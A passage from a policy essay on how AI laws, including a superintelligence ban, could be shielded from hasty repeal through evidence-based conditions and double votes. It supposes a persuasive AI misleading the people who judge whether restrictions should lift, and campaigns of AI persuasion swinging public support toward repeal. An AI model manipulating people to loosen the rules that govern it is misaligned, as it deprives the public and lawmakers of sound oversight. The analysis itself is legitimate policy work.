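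A law can also specify in advance which evidence would justify changing it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions after alignment researchers have solved problems for years and experts broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. The decision would then depend more on evidence than on public mood. But whoever judges whether the conditions are met could be misled by a persuasive AI, or could keep raising the standard because lifting the restrictions would end their job.

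Another option is to delay repeal without requiring a larger majority. Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, in identical form, with a general election in between. A similar rule for an AI law would give AI's influence time to fade, which it does quickly. In the most extreme campaign calculated earlier, support for a law dropped from 80 to 41.6 percent by the next day, but was back at 74.6 percent after ten months. A second vote at that point would probably save the law. If people still wanted repeal, they would get it. But the campaign could be repeated before the second vote, so the delay would make persuasion more expensive without stopping it.

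MIRI's researchers would add that wrongly banning superintelligence is a less serious mistake than wrongly allowing it, because a later government can lift an unnecessary ban but nobody can undo an extinction. This is a strong argument if the risk is anywhere near the 10 percent that they say many experts estimate. Somebody who thinks the risk is negligible will mainly see the harm from waiting, some of which is also permanent, because people will die of diseases that better AI might have cured.

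The argument also applies to only a small part of AI law. It could justify making a ban on superintelligence very hard to repeal, but it gives no reason to protect a 72-hour reporting deadline that way. If the deadline proves too short, or a persuasive campaign leads legislators to extend it by mistake, they can correct it the following year.
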